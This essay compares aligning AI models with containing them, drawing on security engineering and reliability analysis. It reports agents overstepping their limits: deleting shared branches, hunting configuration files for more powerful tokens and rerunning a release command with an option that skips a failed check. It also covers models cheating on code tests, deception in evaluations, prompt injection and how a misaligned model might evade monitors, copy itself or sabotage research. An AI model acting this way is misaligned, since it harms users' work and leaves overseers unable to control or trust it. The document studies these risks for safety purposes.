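# Making AI systems trustworthy versus designing so that trust is unnecessary

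## Two ways to make a powerful AI system safe

Developers have two broad ways to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer. One is to train the model inside it not to try to do harm, with the aim of giving people good reason to trust it. The other is to build the rest of the system so that little harm follows whatever the model tries, with the aim that safety does not depend on trusting the model. Laboratories do some of each, and people who work on AI safety disagree about how far each can be relied on.

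A small case involving a coding agent from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows the difference. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes several cases adapted from an internal log of the agent's misbehavior. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match those it took to be old, and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

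One remedy is a model that asks the user before deleting anything it wasn't clearly asked to delete. The other is an account that cannot delete branches on the shared server, so the command fails regardless of why the model issued it.

A model here is a trained neural network that turns an input, usually text, into an output. It cannot delete anything by itself. Its output has effects only through the system around it, which consists of the software that runs its commands, the account they run under, and any checks or people between a command and its result. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line.

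The first remedy changes the model's trained disposition, which is what training makes it tend to do across situations, including ones nobody tested. Alignment is the work of giving a model dispositions that match what its developers and users intend. A misaligned model tends to pursue something they do not want. Restricting the account is containment, a limit outside the model on what it can reach or do, which should hold whatever the model's dispositions are. Some authors call this "control".

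Anthropic took another approach to the branch case. It left the hazard (the potential source of harm) in place, which was the account's power to delete other people's work. As a safeguard, it added a classifier model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and blocks commands the user has not authorised. In a test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, the classifier let 17% through, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. Removing the account's permission to delete shared branches would prevent such errors for this action, but the agent then could not delete them for a user who really wanted them gone. Chemical engineers have argued for decades over the same choice between removing a hazard and guarding against it.

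### Trusting and relying

Trusting a colleague is different from trusting a lock. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that we rely on people or things whenever we count on their regular behaviour, but trust people when we count on their good will toward us. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, as a lock's owner is when it jams, but he would not have betrayed them. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

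Baier also explained that people accept that vulnerability because they cannot look after everything they value alone, and anyone in a position to look after something is also in a position to damage it. Similarly, an AI agent with enough access to tidy a code repository can also wreck it, unless someone can separate the access needed for each.

Trust is usually limited to a particular task or thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes Russell Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X", while Baier preferred to say that A trusts B with some valued thing C. She gives the example of a babysitter who exceeds what was entrusted to him by painting the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better. He means well but has still acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter. The agent that deleted the branches is much like him. Good intentions toward the user, supposing a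 model can have them, would not have been enough, because the agent also needed to recognise the limits of its job.

Researchers disagree about whether a model is the kind of thing one can trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that AI systems have no goodwill and no motive to act in our interests, so the kind of trust we place in a doctor does not fit them. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) takes no side on whether an AI could ever be a person, but points out that developers' safety plans already assume different answers. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude discusses the model as something one might trust. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" without agency, which *Honesty and Its Limits* argues should be judged only on its reliability, as a calculator would be.

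Whether relying on an AI system counts as trust matters less for safety than it might seem. Even without the good will in Baier's account of trust, the vulnerability remains, because someone who gives an agent permission to delete shared work depends on what the agent does with it. Here, trusting a model means leaving it able to do harm because one has confidence in its trained dispositions. That confidence has to cover more than confidence in a lock does, since a locksmith can test the few things a lock does, while an agent with a command line meets situations that no tester thought of. Limits on the agent reduce how much that confidence has to cover, as they do between people. The Stanford entry notes that, past some point, the more one monitors and constrains a person, the less one is trusting them.

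### Four reasons an agent does harm

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and the two remedies do not apply equally to all four.

The most common problem in the examples is overeagerness, where the agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but does more than the user would approve. Training can address this directly by teaching restraint. Limits can also address it if they are thorough. In another case from the log, an agent ran into an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Restricting that agent's account would have achieved little if it could still read a file containing a more powerful token.

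An agent can also misjudge how far the effects of an action will spread. It might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or a colleague's branch for its own. These mistakes don't come from a bad aim that alignment could correct. A more knowledgeable model will make fewer of them, and training it to check before irreversible steps should catch some of the rest, but containment looks more dependable because it works even when nobody notices the error.

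The third reason is prompt injection, in which a malicious outsider hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, but attackers can keep trying new wordings. Containment limits what a successful attacker gains because, for example, an agent with no access to passwords cannot leak them.

The last case is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not currently see this in practice, though they evaluate every model for it before release. Only alignment removes the cause. Containment can still prevent the harm, but this is much harder than preventing harm from a mistake, because a misaligned model may be looking for a way around the containment.

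Anthropic concludes that blocking the action is the right defence in every case. The great advantage of working outside the model is that people can stop a command without finding out why the agent issued it. Finding out may be impossible when the four reasons produce identical commands. The drawback is that a fixed limit can't take purpose into account. It treats a command to delete shared branches the same way whether or not the user wants them deleted. When a task requires a dangerous permission, the limit has to permit it, and safety then depends on how the model is disposed to act or on whoever is checking it.

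### Limits that a program cannot change

A limit on a program does little good if the program can switch it off. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied this idea to AI in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), writing that the controls on a model must sit outside it. He credited the idea to information security in the 1970s. It goes back at least to James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the United States Air Force.

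The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who wrote their own programs. Guarding the building did nothing about a malicious user who was entitled to log in. Anderson's panel of specialists proposed building systems around what they called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the allowed operations in the cells. The panel set three requirements for any mechanism that does this checking:

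- it must be tamper-proof;
- every request must go through it;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell system of the time failed on these counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read or write data, the operating system did this for it, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. If the operating system is counted as part of the checking mechanism, then that mechanism contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

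Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Schroeder explained how a machine can stop a program from widening its own access to memory. A register in the processor records which stretch of memory the running program may use. A program that could change the register could give itself access to all of memory, so the processor allows changes only when a special bit is on. A user's program can turn that bit on only in the same step that hands control to the supervisor, the program that manages all the others, so the user's program never runs with the bit on.

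Many restrictions on AI agents do not meet this standard. An instruction not to delete shared branches is only more input to the model, and it works only as far as the model is disposed to obey. In another case from Anthropic's log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran the command again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic's classifier is a partial improvement. It never reads the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. But the classifier is also a model, so nobody can test it completely, and how well it works also depends on its trained disposition.

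The principle also has a gap, since it protects the enforcement of permissions but does not ensure that the permissions are sensible. A flawless reference monitor would have let the agent delete the branches, because its account had the right to do so. Saltzer and Schroeder covered this with a separate rule, least privilege, under which a program or person should have only the access that the current task needs. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents or errors, so the rule is useful even without an attacker. In the branch case, following it might mean giving the agent an account that can delete branches on the user's machine but only read those on the server. However, someone must decide what access the task needs before the agent starts, and the instruction "clean up old branches" does not specify this.

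### Who still has to be trusted

Making trust unnecessary can therefore mean that, for a particular harm such as the loss of the shared branches, the outcome no longer depends on what the model does. Some trust is still needed. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) accepted that guarantees remove the need for trust where we have them, but argued that all guarantees are incomplete. For example, when auditors check accounts, somebody has to trust the auditors.

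Anderson had met the same problem in engineering. Anyone who designs or maintains a secure system could leave a hidden way in, so he concluded that they must all hold security clearances and be of the highest reliability. Inspecting their work does not fully solve the problem. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed how to alter a compiler, the program that translates human-written code into machine instructions, so that it would add a secret password to the login program. A second alteration would make the compiler insert both alterations into every new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's human-readable code, and anyone reading that code would find nothing wrong.

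It is still usually better to trust the people who build the limits on a model than to trust the model itself. Others can vet these people and hold them to account, and if the builders follow Anderson's third requirement, what they build is small enough to examine. This advantage shrinks if AI systems do the building. In an essay on restricting what advanced AIs can do, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that an AI asked to find weak points in such restrictions might deliberately leave some in place.

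In Carlsmith's simple model, an AI misbehaves when it rates its best option for misbehaving above its best option for cooperating. Alignment changes how the AI rates its options, and containment changes which options it has. Either can change which option the AI prefers, and developers can work on both at once, so they have to decide how much to rely on each, and where. They may need a hard limit on an agent's access to a production database, which a company's live services depend on, but may have to rely on the model to judge which of a user's own files are clutter. Carlsmith thinks restricting options is most promising for systems that fall short of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at every cognitive task. A superintelligent system could find strategies that no human would foresee or recognise, so he argues that developers will probably need a mature science of shaping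 what AIs want by the time anyone builds one.

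## The arguments for building a trustworthy model and for not relying on one

In corporate security, an insider risk is the danger from people who already have legitimate access, such as employees. Nadella thinks companies should see AI models the same way, and his essay is a clear statement of the case for relying on a model as little as possible. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers can trace what ordinary software did to particular lines of code. Nobody can yet trace what a frontier model (one of the most capable available) did to particular training data, or to particular settings of the numbers inside it.
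2. Companies are nevertheless giving these models sensitive data and the power to take important actions.
3. A company remains responsible for what a model does on its behalf, whatever the model's provider has promised.
4. Any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control.
5. So a company should assume from the start that its model is compromised, and should keep the controls outside it.

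Nadella concludes that the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least".

The inability to trace a model's workings is a weaker argument against relying on it than it first appears. People rely on many things whose workings they cannot trace, including each other, once they have seen enough of how those things behave. Tracing would add some assurance about situations nobody has tried. Without it, confidence in a model has to come from tests, and it weakens as situations differ more from those tested. This is a much stronger reason for caution about an agent with a command line than about a model that only sorts invoices.

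The point about responsibility seems right, but it isn't by itself a reason to prefer containment. A company that must answer for a harm has reason to prevent it by whatever works best, which might be choosing a better-aligned model. The argument is strongest for companies that buy access to a model, because they usually have little say in how the provider trains it but can decide what their own accounts permit. A laboratory that trains its own models can change both the training and the permissions, and the essay gives no reason to neglect either.

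The comparison with employees also supports both arguments. Nadella mentions practices that companies have refined over decades, such as establishing identity, limiting privileges and logging activity. But companies also interview applicants, check references and keep the most sensitive jobs for people who have earned trust.

His conclusion therefore needs a qualification. If two systems have identical limits, the one with the better-aligned model is safer, because any limits that allow a system to be useful also leave some harm possible. It is sensible to design the limits so that they rely on the model as little as possible, but how little a system relies on its model is a poor measure of how safe the whole system is.

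### Nadella's design principles

Nadella proposes seven principles for building such systems. He says organisations should decide for themselves what a model can access and do, and should contain it from the start. This includes having what he calls an emergency brake, so that an authorised person can always pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. An important outcome should not depend on one model alone, and models should not be responsible for checking their own work.

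Other principles concern evidence. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and auditors should be able to work out how a result was produced without relying on the model's explanation. Organisations should keep testing the whole system, including how it handles failures and attacks. When something goes wrong, they should notify the people affected and tell the industry which controls failed.

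Nadella also wants models to reason in a form that people can read. Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before answering. He calls access to it non-negotiable but does not think anyone should depend on it, because nobody knows how to make it consistently faithful to the model's actual reasoning. He also recommends using models to test each other, but warns that this can end in "nested black boxes", where one model that nobody understands is used to monitor another.

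The essay sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the problems that remain. Nine days after the essay appeared, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced Microsoft products for containing the risk from agents. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that these products give each agent a risk score and reduce what it may do as the score rises. An agent gets access for a single task, and never more authority than the person it works for. In March, Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your frontier transformation* (2026) had already promoted tools for assessing the risk from agents the way security teams assess the risk from human users.

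One of the October products is close to the arrangement Nadella warned about. When an agent's risk score changes, other AI agents, called Guardian Agents, investigate and can contain it on their own. Riley notes that people still control the policies and approval rules. If the Guardian Agents misjudge a case, safety depends on the fixed limits underneath them.

The commercial interest behind the essay is a reason to look at what it leaves out, though it does not make the argument wrong. Nadella says more advanced models will need more advanced containment, but he does not discuss how well containment would work against a capable model that was trying to defeat it. Companies that sell models have a matching interest in persuading customers that the models deserve trust.

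### How much safety containment adds

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives two reasons for wanting containment in his essay *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*. Containment might allow developers to use a model that they know is not aligned well enough, for instance to get its help with safety research sooner. It might also serve as a backup in case a model is less aligned than they think. Leike thinks containment is worthwhile as a backup, but he doubts that developers can safely use a model they know is poorly aligned.

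Containment adds safety only to the extent that the model would find it hard to overcome. To judge this, developers need to know what the model can do. They can ask a red team, people who play the attacker, to get the model to try its best to defeat the safeguards. But the red team may not think of every strategy, and no one knows how to be sure that a test has drawn out everything a model can do, especially on a vague task such as subtly sabotaging research. If the red team underestimates the model, the containment might add very little safety, and the developers would not find out from their tests.

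People who knowingly run a model that may be hostile need good evidence that containment will hold. If they are already fairly confident in the model, containment can be useful as extra protection even when they don't know how much it adds, as long as it takes few resources. Leike thinks that having a more trusted model check for suspicious output takes few resources and has almost no downside, though how much this adds also depends on whether it tends to fail in the same cases as alignment.

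Leike answers this difficulty by pointing out that the red team only has to estimate a model's ability to defeat the safeguards, which could be easier than aligning the model, and that testers can set up exercises where it is obvious whether an attempt succeeded. One reader of the essay proposed giving the model more help during tests than it would have in use, as an engineer might test a bridge with more weight than it will carry. If the safeguards still hold, there should be some margin. However, extra help may improve a model in some ways and not in others, so it cannot fully make up for an ability that the testers failed to draw out.

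A more important reply is that alignment has the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. Developers measuring how much a training method has improved a model's dispositions also have to worry about situations that nobody tested, and the model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. With containment, testers can at least tell a model to try to break out and see whether it does. Leike's argument is a good reason not to declare a dangerous model safe on the basis of the limits around it, but it is no reason to think that developers can measure the effect of alignment any better.

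The argument is strongest for limits that depend on a person or a weaker model noticing that something is wrong, because a more capable model can produce work whose flaws are harder to notice. It is weaker for limits that work without anyone noticing a problem, such as denying an account permission to delete shared branches. Designers still need to rule out other ways to get that permission, and a more capable model might find one they missed. But if the mechanism that enforces the limit is small enough to test completely, as Anderson required in 1972, they need to know less about the model's abilities.

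Containing today's models seems fairly tractable, but Leike thinks it adds little because these models pose little risk from misalignment. It is unclear whether the same techniques would work on models far beyond human ability. That leaves a period in between when models are capable enough to be dangerous but people can still contain them, and much of the disagreement is about how long that period will last.

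Carlsmith thinks containment could in principle work even on superintelligent systems, but expects that people would need superhuman help with it. That help would have to come from AI systems that people had good reason to trust, perhaps built up in stages from weaker ones. Carlsmith considers it extremely dicey to rely on systems that might be colluding with the one being contained. So beyond some level of capability, even containment seems to require a trustworthy model.

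Leike would rather build "something that you can actually trust", which helps only if people can do it. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules, but the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment. These signs are encouraging, but better scores on measured behaviour do not show what a model would do in situations that nobody has measured.

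### Which approach stops working first

A more detailed argument for favouring alignment compares the range of models over which each approach makes a difference. Models at the bottom of a single scale of capability are too weak to take over the world even without special containment, while those at the top could do it despite the best containment anyone can build. Containment prevents a takeover only by models in between. If, in invented units, the weakest model able to take over without special containment scores 200, and a reasonable effort at containment raises that threshold to 225, then containment matters for misaligned models scoring between 200 and 225.

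What people hope to gain in that range is time to get safety research out of the models. Let r(c) be the rate at which this research gets done when the best models have capability c. If c₀ is the level at which an uncontained model could take over, and c₁ the level at which a contained one could, then the research gained is the area under r between the two:

research gained = ∫ r(c) dc, from c₀ to c₁

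A little more work on containment slightly raises the upper limit, c₁, and the extra research this yields is roughly that rise multiplied by r(c₁), the productivity of models at that limit. More capable models will probably be more productive, so a range of higher capability is worth more than a lower one of the same width. Alignment also has a range, which consists of the models that would have tried to take over without alignment work but do not because of it.

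Those who favour alignment expect it to work over a wider range of model capability than containment, and up to a higher level, mainly because of the obstacles researchers face in each case. Someone improving containment faces the model itself, which may be searching for whatever they have missed, and extending containment to a more capable model means facing a stronger opponent. Someone improving alignment works with training algorithms and data, which are difficult but do not plan, and which need not become much harder to handle each time the model becomes more capable. Many people who think a superintelligence could be aligned also think it would be much harder to contain one. If they are right, it would be a little surprising if alignment did not also outlast containment as models approached that level.

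One reply is that training can work against developers more than this suggests. Developers train models by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its outputs score better. If the score is an imperfect measure of good behaviour, the procedure tends to produce whatever scores well, including behaviour that only looks good. Alignment is especially exposed to this problem because developers optimise directly for it. They can avoid training a model against its safeguards, which then only have to withstand the model's own efforts to get around them. On this view, alignment might fail before containment does, and developers would then have to rely on containment for the models that come next.

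Some evidence supports the worry about training. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike describes concerning behaviour in early models that had undergone a lot of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for getting results. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on the tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. People who expect alignment to last do so partly because they think models first acquire fairly benign habits from imitating human text, and that only a great deal of reinforcement learning would erase them. But developers have been using much more of it. Leike nevertheless thinks that alignment increasingly looks solvable. The early models give reason for concern about one way of training, but they don't establish that training will undo alignment before a capable model escapes containment.

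Another reply is that the range starts much lower, because a model can do serious damage without being capable of taking over the world. A weaker model with lasting aims of its own could deliberately do poor safety research, steer the research in a bad direction, or set up copies of itself on a laboratory's computers without permission. Stopping this could affect whether the next generation of models is aligned at all. Containment can also help with a model without grand aims. If a model cheated on 10% of difficult, hard-to-check tasks and safeguards cut that to 2%, its work would be much more useful.

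This seems to be the stronger of the two replies. Counting only models that could take over the world leaves out most situations in which people would use containment in the near future, including nearly all ordinary mistakes by agents. However, the reply does not address the claim about the upper limit. Containment might well be useful sooner than the argument assumes and still stop working before alignment does.

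People also disagree about how far containment could raise that limit. Defenders argue that developers can severely hinder a misaligned model by limiting its opportunities to think in secret and examining its suspicious actions. They particularly value preventing a model from running unauthorised copies of itself, since the copies would have much longer to plan. Limiting a model's permissions may also be more reliable than judging each of its actions. Critics accept some of this but expect capable models to be good at finding ways out.

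A limit that a model could eventually overcome may still be worth having. If a model chooses between misbehaving and cooperating as Carlsmith describes, lowering its chance of success can lead it to cooperate even when success remains possible. This weakens the idea that containment stops being useful at a sharp capability threshold. A moderately misaligned model might cooperate at a capability level where a more ambitious one would take the risk, so the usefulness of containment depends partly on how well alignment has gone.

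### Whether containing a model makes it adversarial

Some people worry that containment could help bring about the misalignment it is meant to guard against. They suggest that if developers treat today's models as enemies to outwit, people might write about it, and some of that writing might end up in the training data for later models. If those models learn from it that an AI assistant is a prisoner looking for a way out, they may act like one when they get an opportunity.

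If this were true and the effect were large, it could be a reason to give up containment altogether. It is much less relevant to a laboratory that will contain its models anyway and is only deciding how much more to invest, because most of the damage might come from containing them at all. Even people who take the worry seriously do not generally think it justifies dropping containment.

One response is that a model so easily influenced by text about containment would be fragile in other ways too, and therefore less useful, so developers have a reason to fix the problem. Much of the model's behaviour will also come from direct training in how an assistant should act. However, training could make a model adversarial gradually, without any single document turning it hostile, and such a model might still do well at the tasks developers reward.

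Another response is that an aligned model should see containment as a reasonable precaution, given that people cannot yet verify its intentions. It might help if developers were honest with models about the limits and about how likely they think it is that a given model is misaligned. Carlsmith suggests restricting what a model can get by misbehaving and also making cooperation more attractive by the model's own values, possibly by making deals with it. That would require some way to learn what the model values and to make promises it had reason to believe, but it would make containment look less like imprisonment.

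The form of containment probably matters too. Being unable to delete the company's database does not usually make ordinary employees feel accused. Nadella says that treating models as insider risks does not mean they are necessarily malicious. Least privilege applies to every program and person, so it singles nobody out. The worry applies more to elaborate attempts to catch a model betraying its developers. If the effect is real, it is a reason to prefer plain limits on access wherever they would work as well, and to explain the other measures to the model.

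### Whether a contained model can do useful safety research

One of the main hopes for containment is that it will let people use dangerous models to solve alignment. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) argues that containment addresses the wrong obstacle. In his deliberately simple picture, laboratories first have AI that is roughly as capable as humans and can greatly speed up research. Later they build superintelligence, which he expects to be extremely dangerous unless someone has solved hard technical problems beforehand. He argues that the main danger in the earlier stage is that the AI will fail to solve those problems and people will think it has succeeded.

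This could happen without scheming, in which a model deliberately deceives its developers in pursuit of its own aims. The AI might produce what Wentworth calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Researchers often catch such work by trying it out, but here the decisive test would be to build a superintelligence, and failure could be fatal. The AI might also flatter researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. If they asked it to criticise its own proposal, it might give them reassuring arguments with subtle holes. A laboratory could establish that its model was not scheming and still go ahead, relying on a bad solution. Adding more stages does not remove the difficulty, because each generation of AI then has to help make the next one both safe and capable of solving the problem for its successor.

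Wentworth considers estimates of 2% to 20% sensible for the chance that early AI schemes successfully. But he attributes most of the danger to other sources, so he concludes that research aimed at early scheming can do little to reduce the total danger.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of containment research, called this a reasonable account of the research's limitations but denied that it justified giving the work only a small share of effort. In a reply to Wentworth, Shlegeris argued that it is clearly good to stop scheming AIs from escaping or from sabotaging research on a large scale. Shlegeris also counted getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of the field's task. Researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes, which was technically simpler, and hoped to do more work on getting useful research from scheming models. About eight months later, Wentworth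 wrote that the two had identified their real disagreement but had not argued it through. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Others in the same discussion argued that if scheming made models useless for research, companies would have a strong reason to slow down until they had dealt with it. Containment that made those models useful would weaken this reason, and companies might use them to build more capable AI faster. One reply was that the same is true of almost anything that gives developers better options. That is fair, but the effect could still be large. The benefit to safety depends on what companies choose to do with the models.

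Slop is also a problem for alignment. A model can sincerely try to help and still be wrong, and in that case its good intentions don't help researchers who cannot check its work. Still, an aligned model has an advantage over a misaligned one under containment. It would put its best effort into the research and, if training had gone well, would point out its own doubts. A misaligned model might do only enough to satisfy whoever was checking, even if containment had removed every chance of open sabotage. Deals might improve its effort, but the researchers would still have to judge whether they were getting the work they had bargained for.

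In August 2026 Anthropic published evidence that AI can do some real alignment research. Its researchers had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, and scored each method by how much of the gap between the starting performance and a perfect score it closed. For deception, the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also made models safer in a separate test with multi-turn conversations, and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This is evidence against any claim that AI research on alignment is bound to be slop. But the agents had scores to guide them, and Wentworth's worry is about problems where nobody has a reliable score. The experiment also didn't test whether developers can get good work out of a misaligned model under containment.

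## How much protection layers add when they can fail together

Leike's reason for keeping containment as a backup is that a model may turn out less aligned than its developers think. How much the backup is worth depends on two chances. The model has to attempt something harmful, and then every safeguard has to fail to stop it:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that every safeguard fails, given an attempt

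An attempt here is any action that would cause harm if nothing stopped it, whether it is deliberate or happens because the model has mistaken a colleague's branch for its own. Suppose a model makes an attempt in one task out of 50, and its safeguards miss one attempt in ten. Harm then occurs in one task out of 500. Training that halved the number of attempts would reduce this to one in 1,000, as would improving the safeguards so that they missed only one attempt in 20.

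The formula alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either alignment or containment. To choose between them, a laboratory would need to know what each halving would require and whether its safeguards fail as rarely as it believes. The failure rate is harder to establish than it looks.

### When safeguards fail independently

If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, an attempt gets past all three one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Layering is attractive because several moderately reliable safeguards can together protect as well as an excellent one that nobody knows how to build.

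Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. Ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion, far less often than a single technique that fails one time in 100. But if the ten always failed in the same cases, they would fail together one time in ten, and the single technique would be ten times safer.

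Multiplying failure rates also assumes that each layer can act on the attempt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) illustrates this with invented failure rates for a model that answers questions from a company's documents. The model refuses 60% of malicious instructions typed by a user, a filter on incoming messages catches 70%, and a filter on answers catches 50%, so 6% get through. When the instruction is a prompt injection in a retrieved document, 42% get past the same three layers, mainly because the filter on incoming messages never receives the document. Requests for documents that the user has no right to see always get past all three layers, and only a limit on access stops them.

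### Shared causes of failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several safeguards at once. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the study of these failures, and its first guideline on modelling them appeared in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*.

In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) searched about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations for common cause failures, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. They explain that a shared failure needs both a root cause and something that couples the safeguards. If one technician calibrates all the level sensors on a tank using the wrong method, every sensor will be wrong. Sand in a pipe can wear out two similar valves together. Engineers can remove the cause, such as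 by filtering out the sand, or weaken the coupling by moving the devices apart or using different kinds, although technicians get less practice with each kind when there are several.

The beta-factor model is a common way to put a number on this. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable every layer at once, and that the rest are independent. If each safeguard fails with probability q, the chance that n layers all fail is approximately

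βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

If each layer fails with probability q = 0.1 and a tenth of its failures are shared by every layer, a shared failure has probability 0.01. Two layers then fail together with probability 0.01 + 0.09², or about 0.018, compared with 0.01 if their failures were independent. Three layers fail together with probability 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011, compared with 0.001 if their failures were independent.

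| Number of layers | No shared failures | A tenth shared | Half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

When a tenth of each layer's failures come from shared causes, the third layer cuts the risk by about 40% instead of 90%, and the fourth cuts it by about 6%. In this model, no number of layers brings the risk below βq. Halving β would lower the risk with three layers to about 0.006, so after three layers it is better to work on the shared causes than to add a fourth.

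Shared causes of failure matter even more when the individual safeguards are good. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand analyze a system of three reliable components that needs at least two of them to work. Only 10% of each component's failures are shared, yet shared failures account for about 87% of the system's failure probability. As components improve, the chance that independent failures coincide falls much faster than the chance of a shared failure, which falls only in proportion to each component's failure probability.

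Engineers have also tended to underestimate how often failures are shared. Hauge and colleagues suggest values of β between 11% and 20% for different types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. These estimates are rough. Of 346 level sensors, 54 had dangerous hidden failures, and 13 of those occurred in three shared events. β for these sensors is 13%, 18% or 24%, depending on how one counts an event that disables nine sensors at once.

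The simple model is too pessimistic in one respect, because a shared cause often leaves some of the layers working. *TPK4120*, Vatn's (2022) lecture notes on reliability, describes a Norwegian method that corrects for this by halving the shared part when any one of three layers is enough to prevent the harm. In the example with q and β both at 0.1, this lowers the probability that all three layers fail together from 0.011 to 0.006. A third layer is therefore more worthwhile than the simple model suggests, though still much less so than if the layers failed independently.

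### Overlap between AI systems

Nobody can carry a value of β over from valves to AI systems, but two experiments in 2026 measured overlap between AI systems directly.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program. In the new version, AI coding agents wrote the programs, using 23 different models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed an initial screening, and the researchers ran them on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Using different languages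 did not prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages that each failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

Redundancy still helped. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the failures by single programs, and voting is good at overruling a program like that. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

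Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied automatic checks on the actions an agent proposes, a safeguard closer to containment. Of the 1,119 actions in the test set, 560 were dangerous enough that a check should block them. One check was a set of 174 rules that look for particular patterns in the text of a command, and the others were AI models acting as judges.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the AI judges missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, both would miss about 1.4%, and both missed 1.3%. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss about 1.1% if their failures were independent, but both missed 5.2%. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a little under half of each judge's failures being shared, close to the last column of the table above. Judges from different companies also missed some of the same actions, and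 Yang found no clear advantage in mixing companies.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much protection it added. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by about a fifth, but any three of the AI judges together would already have stopped every additional dangerous action they blocked. The results also depended on whether referring an action to a human counts as stopping it. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count and 9.8% if they do not. Its value therefore depends on the person who receives the referrals, who may or may not miss the same actions as the judge.

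This is good evidence that two AI judges add much less protection than two independent layers would. The evidence that rules and judges fail independently is weaker, since it rests on only seven actions that both missed, and Yang does not claim to have established that they do. A layer that fails independently can also still miss a lot. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions from an area they were not written for.

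AI judges' errors may also overlap more in future. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as their capabilities increase, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If errors keep becoming more correlated, a second AI judge will add less protection over time.

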